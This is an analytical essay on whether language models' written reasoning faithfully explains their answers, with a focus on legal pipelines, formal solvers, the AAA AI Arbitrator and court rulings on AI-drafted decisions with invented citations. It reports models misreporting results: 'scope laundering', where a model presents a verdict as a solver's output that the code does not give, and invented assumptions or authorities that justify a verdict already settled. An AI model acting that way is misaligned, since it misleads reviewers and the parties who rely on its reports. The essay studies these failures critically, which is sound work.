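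A deeper disagreement is about what counts as faithful. Wang and colleagues include only cases where the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, and they treat a strong effect of the shared concepts as evidence of faithfulness. But if the model had settled on its answer before reasoning, the concepts behind that answer would probably be active in both runs, and removing them would lower the answer's probability. The same case could therefore count as faithful for Wang and colleagues and as post-hoc for Cox and colleagues. Wang and colleagues test whether the reasoning draws on the same concepts as the model's direct answer, while Cox and colleagues test whether the model needed the reasoning to reach its answer.

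### Can unfaithful reasoning still inform a reader?

Barez and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought can't explain a model's answer without further checks. Their main argument is that a language model processes many relationships in parallel, while written reasoning is a single sequence of steps, so the text may describe only one of several routes to the answer. Asked for the square root of 144, a model might simultaneously recall that 12 × 12 = 144, apply a method for finding roots and match the question to similar ones. Barez and colleagues admit that the evidence for this parallel processing comes mostly from smaller models.

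Defenders of the opposing view argue that reasons can help a reader even if the model didn't use them to reach its answer. A doctor can use textbook reasons to check a model's diagnosis, even if the model copied it from a similar case. To help someone monitor a model for misconduct, the reasoning only has to reveal some sign of what the model is doing.

A stronger argument applies to difficult tasks. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, the text is part of the computation. Two results support this. Changing a fifth of the numbers before the commitment boundary altered 39% of gpt-oss-20b's answers, and randomising the reasoning sharply reduced GPT-4's accuracy on multiplication but not on addition.

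Models sometimes do better when they write meaningless tokens such as dots, and models trained on corrupted steps can perform about as well as models trained on correct ones. A model that needs to write something before answering therefore may not depend on what the words mean. For competition maths, however, the altered numbers showed that the content clearly mattered.

Both sides can be right about different tasks, and Barez and colleagues accept that researchers should assess faithfulness task by task. A model probably relies heavily on its written steps in a long damages calculation, but the argument from difficulty gives little reason to trust those steps when a capable model can judge a short clause just by reading it. A lawyer can still check the stated reason against the clause, as the doctor can with a diagnosis, but that check supports only that one verdict.

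One objection is that people also rationalise their decisions. Barez and colleagues reply that it is reasonable to ask more of a model, because researchers can inspect its activations but may not inspect a judge's thoughts. This reply is weaker for the systems that most people use, because inspection is expensive and works poorly on the largest models.

### Early verdicts in a pipeline

Most of these experiments test reasoning within a single call, so applying their results to pipelines requires some inference. But each call in a chain runs the same kind of model and can settle early on an answer to its own prompt. The small models leaned towards an answer at the colon, which makes it more plausible that an extraction call could settle on "no" before it lists any obligations.

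In an open design, the final call can read the clause, so it may contradict the list. But the anachronism results suggest that it won't always do so, since those models abandoned correct answers when the text in their context pointed to different ones. A mistake in the first call can therefore cause an error in a later call that would have been right by itself. In a bottleneck, any slant in the list carries over into the verdict.

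Removing the verdict from the text passed between calls won't necessarily remove its influence. When Peng and colleagues told models to hide the answer, the models used slightly fewer of its words, but the answer influenced their writing more. An extraction call told to "list the obligations but do not give a conclusion" could do the same if it can see the question. Besides hiding the question from that call, designers can require quotations before any call sees the answer options. Results from model judges support this, although the judges' prompts still included the labels.

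A designer can also test for an early verdict without access to the model's activations. In a separate run, they can give the model the extraction prompt but ask for the verdict immediately, before it writes the list. If the pipeline's final verdict nearly always matches that first answer, even when the first answer is wrong, the list probably isn't correcting much. The list swap suggested earlier can show whether the final call uses the list at all. Even if it does, the model may already have settled on the verdict when it wrote the original list in the extraction call.

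## Pipelines that have a program or a second model carry out the reasoning

Telling a model to base its answer on its steps often fails, so some researchers have one model write the steps and a program or another model work out the answer from them. If that second component sees only the steps, they act as a bottleneck between the first model and the answer.

### From selected facts to programs

An early system of this kind came from DeepMind. Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, split every step of a logic problem into two calls:

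1. The selection call receives the question and a list of facts, and picks the facts needed for one step.
2. The inference call receives only those facts, without the question, and writes one new fact that follows from them.
3. The system adds the new fact to the list and repeats the process a fixed number of times. The last new fact is the answer.

In one problem, the task is to find Greg's colour. The selection call picks "Brian is a lion" and "Brian is white", and the inference call infers from them that lions are often white. In the next round, the inference call combines this with "Greg is a lion" and infers that Greg is white.

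When the model could write freely in the selection step, it often made up facts. Creswell and colleagues therefore had it score the facts already on the list and took the highest-scoring one. On ten logic tasks, a model with 7 billion parameters was right 58.75% of the time with this system and 41.32% with chain-of-thought. A model 40 times larger reached 44.03% with chain-of-thought.

The inference call has to work from the selected facts, but the selection call's prompt includes the question. If the list includes a white lion and a green lion, the choice between them determines Greg's colour. Creswell and colleagues consider it an advantage that a reader can see which lion the model used. But the reader can't see why the model chose that lion, and it may have done so to fit a colour it had already settled on.

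The inference call is also still a language model, so it can draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, replaced it with a program. A model translates the question into a chain of symbolic steps, such as code, and a deterministic solver computes the answer from them. This beat ordinary chain-of-thought on 9 of 10 benchmarks. The relative gains were 21.4% on relational inference, 6.3% on maths, 5.5% on questions that combine several facts, and 3.4% on planning. (A relative gain of 6.3% on a score of 60 is a little under 4 points.)

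Lyu and colleagues say that this design guarantees a faithful explanation. *Logic-LM* (2023) makes a more cautious claim about a similar system, that the reasoning is faithful as long as the model has formulated the problem correctly. That condition confuses faithfulness with source fidelity. Even if the translation is wrong, the solver's answer comes from it, so the translation still explains the answer. A correct translation adds source fidelity, which gives people a reason to believe the answer.

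The guarantee can also hold trivially. A model could write a program whose only line returns "no", and that program would be a perfectly faithful explanation of the answer "no".

### The change-of-control clause as formal rules

Legal rules have exceptions, which ordinary logic handles awkwardly. Defeasible deontic logic is a formal language designed for them. "Deontic" means that it can express obligations [O], permissions [P] and prohibitions [F], and "defeasible" means that one rule can override another. A rule has the form

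r: a₁, …, aₙ ⇒ c

where r is the rule's name, a₁ to aₙ are its conditions and c is its conclusion. Leaving out the customer's right to terminate, the clause in the supply contract becomes three rules:

- r1: changeOfControl ⇒ [O] giveNotice
- r2: assignment ⇒ [O] obtainConsent
- r3: changeOfControl ⇒ ¬assignment

The facts become inputs, so if a rival buys the supplier, the input is "changeOfControl". The solver searches for a rule that would create a duty to obtain consent and finds only r2, which requires an assignment. The input doesn't include an assignment, and r3 rules one out. The solver can derive a duty to give notice but not one to obtain consent, so the verdict is "no".

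Suppose an amendment lifts the notice duty when the buyer belongs to the supplier's own corporate group:

- r4: changeOfControl, sameGroup ⇒ [P] ¬giveNotice

Now r1 and r4 can conflict, so the translation also has to state that r4 prevails. To prove a conclusion, the solver needs a rule that supports it. For every rule that supports the opposite, the solver must also show either that the rule's conditions don't hold or that a stronger rule defeats it.

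A solver passes the edit tests that language models often fail. If someone changes the condition in r2 from "assignment" to "changeOfControl", the verdict becomes "yes" every time. But a model that misreads the sentence about consent would write that same condition, and the solver would then derive the wrong verdict through valid logic.

### Translating a real code of practice

In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) tested how well models write such rules. They used the complaint-handling section of an Australian consumer code for telecoms companies, for which experts had already written 52 formal rules. With a single prompt, OpenAI's o3 matched 36 of them (69%) in both conditions and conclusion. When compared with the experts' version, every model always chose correctly between obligation, permission and prohibition. The mistakes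 were often in a rule's conditions.

Omissions were another problem. The code lets a company close a complaint only if the consumer consents or the company has complied with certain other clauses. One translation included four permissions to close a complaint but left out the general ban on closing one. A solver using that translation would have no rule to stop a company from closing a complaint without meeting either condition.

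Horner and colleagues also tried a two-stage pipeline. The first call named and described the basic facts, such as "complaint" and "urgent". The second call received the legal text and those names, and wrote the rules. DeepSeek-R1 matched 27 expert rules with the pipeline and 31 with the single prompt. GPT-4o matched 29 when working from DeepSeek-R1's names and 32 with the single prompt. These differences are small, but they don't suggest that splitting the task helps. Changing the model in the second stage made little difference, so Horner and colleagues attribute most of the errors to the first stage.

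Consistent names matter because a solver treats "resolvable15Days" and "resolveIn15Days" as unrelated facts. The models repeatedly generated new names from one passage to the next. In one case, a rule depended on compliance with another clause, but the translation of that clause never used the same name, so the rule could never apply. When Horner and colleagues gave the models their earlier names, the models reused more of those names, but often in the wrong places.

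These models are now well behind the frontier, and newer ones probably make fewer slips of this kind.

### Verdicts that only look computed

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, compared a solver with a model that reasons over the same formal rules. They used passages from non-disclosure agreements, each paired with a statement to check. If P is the passage and H is the statement, then

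- P entails H if "P and not H" is impossible
- P contradicts H if "P and H" is impossible
- otherwise the pair is neutral.

The existing labels reflected how lawyers read contracts, so the researchers relabelled the pairs under these stricter definitions. Of the 109 labels that changed, 89 became neutral. For example, one passage says that the recipient may use information only for the purpose the other party disclosed it for. This doesn't entail that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement may not state the purpose.

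The table shows percent accuracy on the final set of 610 pairs. In the third column, the model translated the text and then gave the verdict itself, as if it had run the solver, a program called Z3. In the fourth, software ran Z3.

| Model | Plain prompt | Model gives the verdict from its translation | Solver gives the verdict | Unusable programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 | 0 |
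| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 | 23.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 | 15.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 | 28.7 |

Always choosing the most common label would score 48%. The solver beat the plain prompt only with Claude. Unusable programs explain only some of the loss with the other models. If we count only the programs that worked, the solver scores about 57% to 64% with DeepSeek, GPT and Qwen, which is still below the plain prompt. The rubric-and-tool experiment showed a similar loss when the model was prevented from answering directly.

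Wang and colleagues conclude that formal structure improves accuracy and that models do best when they give the verdict themselves. The first conclusion is wrong for DeepSeek and GPT, which did slightly better with the plain prompt. The second may be wrong for Claude. The paper's breakdown of Claude's errors with the solver totals only 12% of cases, which implies an accuracy of 88%, not the reported 74.5%. If the breakdown is right, the solver's verdicts were more accurate than Claude's own.

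The most worrying result is what Wang and colleagues call "scope laundering", in which a model presents entailment or contradiction as the solver's result, but running the code gives "neutral". This happened in 15.3% of cases with GPT and 52.5% with Qwen (28.6% if unusable programs are excluded). The fault lies partly in the prompt, which apparently asked for a solver's result without giving the model a solver. Some of these verdicts were correct, but a lawyer who saw the formal rules followed by "entailment" would assume that the verdict had been derived from the rules. A simple remedy is to have the surrounding software run the solver and copy out its result.

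### Assumptions that decide the verdict

Under these strict definitions, even the "no" in the supply contract isn't proved. The clause doesn't rule out a consent requirement elsewhere in the contract, so "the supplier doesn't need consent" would be neutral. A lawyer reaches "no" by assuming that the contract imposes only the duties it states. The three formal rules give "no" only if whoever reads the solver's output likewise assumes that a duty the solver can't derive doesn't exist.

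Wang and colleagues told the models to write such assumptions down as explicit rules, but the models sometimes invented them. For example, one passage only required the parties to return materials on request, but the translation added permissions, further duties to return things, and terms that would outlast the agreement.

The translating model also saw the statement it was supposed to check. Like an extraction call that sees the question, it could have reached a verdict first and then added whatever assumption made the proof work. An invented assumption looks the same whether it was a careless mistake or a post-hoc justification. The project page for *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* lists the interpretability of the translation stage as the remaining challenge, which the solver does not address.

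Hiding the question from the call that translates the contract would help here too. But another call would then have to translate the question using the same names for facts that the first call used, and Horner and colleagues' models struggled to do this.

Other researchers try to make systems more tolerant of bad translations. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes LINC, which translates a problem several times and takes the majority answer. That should help with random errors, but not if every translation misreads the consent sentence in the same way. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) relaxes the logic when the translation contains errors or the problem has no unique answer. This lets a system answer more questions, but without the certainty of a strict proof.

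Wang and colleagues propose a better approach for law but haven't tested it. When the result is neutral, the solver would find the smallest set of assumptions that would change the result, and a lawyer would decide whether to accept them. For the supply contract, the lawyer might see a single question: "Does this clause list every case in which consent is required?"

### What counts as "reasonable"

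Some legal terms are open-textured, meaning that no fixed test settles how they apply to new facts. Suppose the supply contract also bars the customer from unreasonably withholding consent to an assignment. Writing the rule is easy:

- r5: consentWithheld, unreasonable ⇒ [P] assign

But the solver needs an input stating whether the refusal was unreasonable, which is probably what the parties are arguing about. If a language model supplies that input, it makes the real decision and leaves the solver only a trivial proof. The usual doubts about how the model reached its decision still apply.

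A designer could replace "unreasonable" with something easier to check, such as a refusal without written reasons. This would make the reasoning more transparent, but the pipeline would then apply a test that isn't in the contract.

Even experts disagree about how to translate legal text into formal rules. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders independently translated the same provisions of Australian copyright law. The coders agreed on about 3% of the rules, even when differently worded rules with the same meaning counted as a match. After they settled on common terms, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%. Horner and colleagues write that "each encoding is an interpretation", and only a court can say which one is authoritative. So even if a pipeline guarantees that its verdict follows from the rules, there is often no way to guarantee that those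 rules state the law correctly.

### Reasoning that other models can follow

Ordinary prose is more flexible than formal rules, but a solver can't run it. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, use other language models in place of the solver, though only during training. Their method, REMUL, trains a "speaker" model as follows:

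1. The speaker reasons about a question and answers it.
2. The software cuts the reasoning off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines.
3. Three "listener" models receive the question with each shortened version and continue to an answer.
4. The speaker earns a reward for every listener answer that matches its own, up to nine in total.

The method rewards a model for reasoning that others can follow to the same answer, on the premise that such reasoning is more likely to be faithful. Training on this reward alone lowered average accuracy by 3.2 points for Qwen3-14B and 2.2 points for Phi-4. The full method therefore adds a separate round of training on correct answers, without changing the reasoning text.

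With both parts, accuracy rose by 1.8 points for Qwen and 1.5 for Phi. When a hint changed their answers, the models acknowledged it 2.5 points more often. For Qwen, the scores for truncated reasoning and planted mistakes rose by about 0.03 each, on a scale from 0 to 1. These two scores are the best evidence that the answers depend more on the steps, because they measure how changing the reasoning affects the answers.

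All these gains are small. One of the four benchmarks had only 120 questions, so Qwen's 2.6-point gain there is about three answers at most.

The reward also has a weakness, since the listeners see the question. If the question is easy, or if all the models share the same misconception, their answers will match however bad the speaker's reasoning is. The speaker gets the reward for a match even when all the answers are wrong.

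Training a model directly to acknowledge hints raised that measure much more, by 14.5 points for Qwen on the smallest benchmark. But the trained model did worse than the original on both truncation and planted mistakes, so it had learned to mention hints without relying more on its reasoning.

REMUL also made the reasoning slightly easier to read, by about 1 point out of 100 according to a model judge, but readability has little bearing on whether the model depends on its reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that tests of this sort usually assess a whole response, not what each step contributes. A model could depend on its reasoning overall even if half the sentences in it contributed nothing.

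### Checking and repairing each step

A second model can also look for errors before the first one finishes. *LegalReasoner* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this when predicting whether a court would accept a plaintiff's claim. It lists the points in dispute and reasons through them, while a verifier scores each step. If a score is too low, the system classifies the error as one of eight types and applies a matching remedy, such as looking up the statute or checking the step against the facts.

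In one case, a woman slipped in a Hong Kong railway station and sued the operator. The system first applied strict liability, under which the operator could be liable even if it had been careful. After a correction, it applied the right standard, reasonable care. It then rejected the claim, citing the regular inspections, warning signs and cleaning contract.

The system's decision matched the court's in 80.27% of Hong Kong cases, compared with 72.37% for the same base model, Llama-3.1-70B, after ordinary fine-tuning. Without verification and correction, the system's accuracy was 74.49%, so most of its gain over the fine-tuned model came from checking and correcting the steps. Without step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy was 69.49%.

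The gain of nearly 6 points in accuracy from correcting the steps is indirect evidence that they affect the final decisions. But a correction can also add statutes and similar cases to the text, and the model may respond to those directly.

There are also reasons to be careful with the 80%. GPT-4 added material from the court's reasoning and judgment to the case facts. The researchers removed descriptions that gave away the result, but the choice of facts could still favour the side that won. The researchers also used the court's decision to train the verifier. A step scored badly if continuations from it rarely reached that decision, so the training could penalise a sound step that tended to lead to the other outcome.

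Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, apply a similar idea to agents, which may store a bad conclusion and act on it later. Their system, SAVER, drafts an answer in each of four reasoning styles and picks two drafts to audit. The auditor checks them for problems such as missing assumptions, circular reasoning and contradictions. The system then rewrites only the faulty steps and repeats the audit, up to ten times.

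On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, 81.36% of SAVER's reasoning had no detected violations, compared with 24.89% for chain-of-thought. Yuan and colleagues graded the reasoning with the same auditing procedure that guided SAVER's repairs, which favours SAVER. They call the result an improvement in faithfulness, but they measure whether the available evidence supports each step. A model could pass that test with well-supported reasons that had nothing to do with its answer.

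SAVER's own results suggest that this may be happening. Without the repair stage, only 33.68% of the reasoning was free of violations, and repair more than doubled that share. Yet 44.0% of the answers were exactly right without repair, compared with 43.7% for the full system. SAVER did beat chain-of-thought, which got 38.3% of the answers exactly right, but that gain must have come from the other parts of the system.

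A repair can still change an individual answer. One draft gave an arena's capacity as 3,700 seats, a guess based on a range of 3,500 to 4,000. The auditor flagged the guess, and the system replaced it with the exact figure from a source. Across HotpotQA, though, such corrections were either rare or offset by new mistakes.

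## Reports from arbitration and the courts

SAVER's audits are fully automatic. When a language model helps decide a real legal dispute, a person is supposed to check its work, and the result binds the parties. One such pipeline is already used in arbitration, where the parties let a private arbitrator settle their dispute in a written award.

### The AI Arbitrator, stage by stage

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers arbitrations, launched its AI Arbitrator in November 2025. Its launch statement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), limited the system to construction disputes with two parties and no witnesses. The system's main page, *AI Arbitrator*, now also lists commercial disputes of the same kind. Both parties have to opt in. According to the association's *AI Arbitration Explained*, the process is unsuitable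 for complex cases, large claims and anything that needs a hearing.

The parties first submit position statements, evidence and the legal authorities they rely on. The system then works through five stages.

| Stage | What the system writes | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | Summaries of the claims, exhibits and law | The parties can confirm or edit them |
| Case summaries | Summaries of the case, each side's position and the key issues, with a timeline | The parties can comment, for the human arbitrator to consider |
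| Issue summaries | A summary of each key issue | The arbitrator can edit them |
| Issue analysis | An analysis of each key issue | The arbitrator can give feedback |
| Draft award | A proposed decision with reasons | The arbitrator can revise it, and has to finalise and issue it |

The parties can check whether the case summaries are faithful to their sources, but they never see the issue analysis or the draft award and have no part in the stages where the system weighs the arguments. Their comments on the summaries go to the human arbitrator, and it is unclear from the association's descriptions whether the later AI stages use them.

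Suppose a builder claims payment for extra work, and the contract requires notice within 30 days. The system's summary gives the wrong date for the builder's notice, which makes the notice look late. The builder corrects the date. If the draft award still treats the notice as late, only the arbitrator can catch the mistake before the award is final.

This could happen because the draft may not depend on the corrected summary. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* says that the draft cites the record, so the drafting stage can probably consult the original documents as well as the summaries. That would make it an open design, and in open designs models often fail to follow corrected intermediate results. Access to the original documents could also help here, because the builder's documents contain the right date. But if the summary was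 wrong because the model misread a document, the drafting stage may misread it again.

The American Arbitration Association's main page and its explanations for users report no test of whether draft awards follow the checked summaries. Its *AI Arbitrator: Trust by Design* mentions "rigorous testing" and feedback from arbitrators in a pilot. The association could test whether drafts follow the summaries with little effort by rerunning closed cases with one decisive fact changed in the checked summary. It could run each case first with the original documents and then with the documents changed to match, and count how often the draft changed as it should.

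### Speed, cost and training

On its main page, the association advertises cost savings of 35–45% and resolution that is 20–25% faster. The figures appear next to a description of commercial and construction cases, but in its answers to common questions the association says they come from construction cases only. It doesn't state how many cases the figures are based on or how it chose the traditional cases for comparison.

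The association was also quoting these figures before the service existed. In October 2025, three weeks before the launch, it gave the same range for speed, and savings of "35% or greater", from "early testing". The figures may well be right, since drafting takes up a lot of an arbitrator's paid time, but they don't measure the quality of the awards.

According to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025), the association trained the tool on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with help from experts. Awards contain the reasons arbitrators chose to write down. A model trained on them can learn to write plausible reasons without learning to base its decisions on those reasons.

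### An award with invented authorities

In April 2026, a Quebec Superior Court judge in Montreal annulled an arbitral award because, in the judge's view, the arbitrator had delegated his decision to an AI tool (*Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec*, 2026). Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported case of its kind.

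A residential care centre claimed about $1.2 million from a public health authority for places it had kept available. Its contract required written notice of any disagreement within 90 days. The authority refused to pay in November 2021, but the centre didn't send notice until August 2024. After a half-day hearing, the arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late.

The centre and its association first argued that a contract can't shorten the three-year legal time limit for suing. Justice Sheehan rejected this argument, since a Quebec court can't annul an award merely because the arbitrator got the law wrong. He added that the Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar notice clause in a construction case, so there was authority for a result like the arbitrator's.

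The arbitrator hadn't cited it. He cited an article that nobody could find, three court decisions whose reference numbers led to unrelated cases, and an arbitration award that Quebec's legal information service confirmed does not exist. (Mayer Brown writes that every legal citation in the award was hallucinated. Justice Sheehan's finding is narrower. These were the only authorities behind the arbitrator's own reasoning, and the award cited others when it summarised the parties' arguments.)

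The health authority objected that only an expert could establish that the arbitrator had used AI. Justice Sheehan held that proof on the balance of probabilities was enough, and inferred from the invented citations that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to review the result. The judgment doesn't identify a tool or any prompts, so we don't know whether the arbitrator asked a model to decide the case or decided it himself and asked for citations to support his decision.

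That difference matters for working out what caused the outcome. In the first case, the model produced it. In the second, the citations were added to justify a decision a human had already made, so removing them would have changed nothing. Justice Sheehan had to consider the effect on the outcome because Quebec courts weigh how serious a breach of procedure was and how far it affected the award. He found that a party could reasonably think a proper check would have led the arbitrator to reconsider, and concluded that the breach had probably had an important effect. This is a sensible inference for a court, which can't rerun the arbitration without the false citations, but it is still a guess about what would have happened.

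He ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. He also wrote that an award with wrong references or AI drafting should not always be annulled, for example if the use of AI was minimal or concerned a minor point.

The ground for annulment was that the arbitrator had departed from the agreed procedure. Parties who choose the AI Arbitrator agree to an AI draft, so the decision doesn't directly threaten its use. But they also agree to a human decision, so an arbitrator who signed the draft without reviewing it would probably be open to the same objection.

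### *FJL v TGO*

A South African case from July 2026 is often associated with the rule that judges may not delegate decisions to AI, although the court did not decide whether the lower-court judge had used AI, let alone delegated his decision to it. *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026) calls one judge's opinion in the case the leading judicial discussion in the common law world of the risk of such delegation.

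*FJL v TGO* (2026), a case in the High Court of South Africa, was about school fees. A divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge (a lawyer serving temporarily as a judge) ordered that the children stay at the private school, and then ordered that this decision apply while the father tried to appeal. The father challenged the second order before three judges.

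Shortly before the hearing, his lawyers pointed out errors in the acting judge's citations. Some real cases had the wrong reference, and some quotations came from a different judgment or combined two judgments. The acting judge also cited a case that doesn't exist, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", in five paragraphs. Both sides agreed that there were 11 errors, though the list in the appeal judgment has 12 entries. They also agreed that the mother's lawyer had not supplied the false references.

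Two of the three judges, Wright and Mahosi, dismissed the appeal because they thought the order was correct. They expressly declined to discuss AI.

The third, Justice Opperman, agreed with the result but wrote separately. She thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case, but made no finding because the acting judge had not had a chance to respond. She said she would send her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers. She wrote that she would have found a breach of the father's constitutional right to have a court decide his case if she had been able to conclude that a machine was the true decision-maker. She then reconsidered the application using real authorities and reached the same result as the acting judge.

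Justice Opperman also quotes a much stricter rule from *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd*, which the Supreme Court of India decided earlier that month. Under that rule, a decision that relies on invented precedents is no decision at all, even if the precedents did not affect the outcome.

| Decision | What the judges did | Whether the false authorities had to affect the outcome |
|---|---|---|
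| Quebec Superior Court | Annulled the award | The probable effect was one of the factors |
| Justice Opperman in the High Court of South Africa | Upheld the order after applying real law | She did not need to decide, because she looked at the matter afresh |
| Supreme Court of India | Set the decisions aside and sent the case back | No |

Under the Indian rule, nobody has to work out what caused a decision, which may be impossible, but the rule also overturns correct decisions. In the school case, it would have reopened an order that all three judges thought was right, in the middle of the children's school year. Justice Opperman's approach avoids that by supplying new reasons, which justify the order but can't explain why the acting judge made it.

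### The duty to give reasons

Reasons let a losing party understand a decision and consider an appeal, as the English judgment quoted by Hill explains. The two 2026 judgments add that writing reasons can also change the decision. The Quebec Superior Court cites the province's Court of Appeal, which had observed that people who try to justify a decision based on a first impression often discover that it is wrong. Justice Opperman quotes South Africa's Constitutional Court, which calls giving reasons "a discipline which curbs arbitrary judicial decisions".

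On this view, a judge may start with a hunch as long as the verdict can still change. If a model has settled on an outcome and then writes reasons for it, the text may have every feature of a reasoned decision even though no one has tested the outcome by trying to justify it.

Justice Opperman comes close to the definition of faithfulness when she objects to a process in which "the genesis of the conclusion remains concealed or obscure". But the law is usually concerned with who made a decision rather than what caused it. Milo gives the example of an award for which he wrote the first draft in 1999, as an arbitrator's assistant. The losing party claimed that the arbitrator had delegated the decision to Milo. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award, applying the test of whether the arbitrator had "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

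Milo wrote that draft from the arbitrator's views and under his direction, and the arbitrator then edited it heavily. So Milo was, in a sense, drafting reasons for a verdict already known. This was acceptable because the verdict was the arbitrator's, and he could still change his mind as he edited.

The AI Arbitrator reverses the order. It proposes an outcome with reasons, and the human arbitrator then decides whether to adopt them. Human arbitrators see the issue summaries and analyses first, and could form an independent view from them. It would be easier to verify that they had done so if they recorded a provisional decision before opening the draft.

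### Judges rationalise too

One reply is that human judges also decide first and find reasons later, which is surely true of some of them. Neither judgment shows that human reasons are faithful, and the Court of Appeal, in its remark about first impressions, assumes that judges often begin with a conclusion.

A judge remains responsible for the reasons given in a ruling and can be made to answer for them. The Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026) summarises a similar argument, that a court's authority to bind people depends on a justification for the particular case that a human judge has written and can defend. De Oliveira also argues that statistical systems can't supply such a justification because their outputs are only correlations. This second claim is too general, because whether an output depends on the stated reasons varies between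 tasks and designs, and experiments can test it.

There are also limits to holding judges and arbitrators responsible for their decisions. Parties can't cross-examine judges about how they reached a decision, and Quebec arbitrators must keep their deliberations secret. In *FJL v TGO*, Justice Opperman thought it would be improper even to discuss the errors privately with the acting judge. The questions had to go to a professional body, and she spent several pages working out which one, because South African law leaves a gap in the discipline of acting judges.

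Accountability gives a judge a motive to check their reasons and gives other people someone to hold responsible when those reasons are bad, but it doesn't make the reasons faithful. An arbitrator who signs an AI draft can be held responsible in the same way, but can only explain why the draft seemed right. Finding out why the system proposed that outcome would require tests of the system.

### Do reviewers catch bad drafts?

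The case for the AI Arbitrator depends on the human arbitrators who review its drafts. The association states that they are responsible for finding and correcting any deficiencies. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, worries that arbitrators will defer to the draft, a tendency known as automation bias, and that their work could shift from original reasoning to "post-hoc validation". The concern is reasonable, but Gorer gives no numbers.

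No published experiment seems to have tested whether arbitrators or judges notice unfaithful reasoning in an AI-drafted decision. The panel that accepted most of the incorrect security analyses consisted of language models, not people.

Surveys of trust don't measure whether intermediate steps make outputs more faithful. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't. People who already trust AI are also more likely to use it, so this difference doesn't establish the title's suggestion that experience creates trust. More trust would also be harmful if it made reviewers less careful.

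A useful experiment would have to test separately whether the stated reasons are correct and whether they affected the result. Reviewers can catch a wrong reason by comparing it with the documents and the law, but they can't tell from the text whether a sound reason affected the result.

Deference is easier to measure. Researchers could give all arbitrators the same case file, adding a draft award that favours the builder for half of them and one that favours the customer for the other half. If 75% of the first group and 45% of the second decided for the builder, the direction of the draft would have determined the decision of at least 30% of arbitrators. A third group could decide without a draft, to show what arbitrators do on their own.

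In both court cases, the losing side's lawyers found the errors after the decision, and librarians and researchers then confirmed them. The AI Arbitrator has no equivalent check before the award is issued, because the parties, who have the strongest motive to find a mistake, don't see the draft. Letting each party comment on it for a few days would use up some of the time saved, but would probably catch errors that a single reviewer misses.

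### What case reports leave out

Both cases came to light because of false citations. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, which summarizes the Quebec decision, asks how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI without such obvious signs. A program that looks up every citation would have caught most of the errors in both cases, and systems with such a check already exist. If the Quebec arbitrator had used one and replaced the invented authorities with real ones, his award would probably have stood, even if a model had decided the case. Real citations don't guarantee faithfulness either, since a model can cite the right authority without that authority affecting the verdict.

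Court judgments are a poor basis for estimating how common the problem is. They don't record how many arbitrators and judges use AI to draft decisions, and awards are often confidential. A user who leaves in an invented case is far more likely to end up in a law report than one who removes it. A fall in the number of such reports could mean that people had stopped delegating decisions, or only that their tools had stopped inventing cases.

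Case reports can show what procedure people followed and how it failed, but not how often the written reasons match what caused the decision. A court sees each case only once, so it can't change a summary or remove a citation and check whether the same decision-maker reaches the same result. The association could run that test on the AI Arbitrator at every stage up to the draft award.
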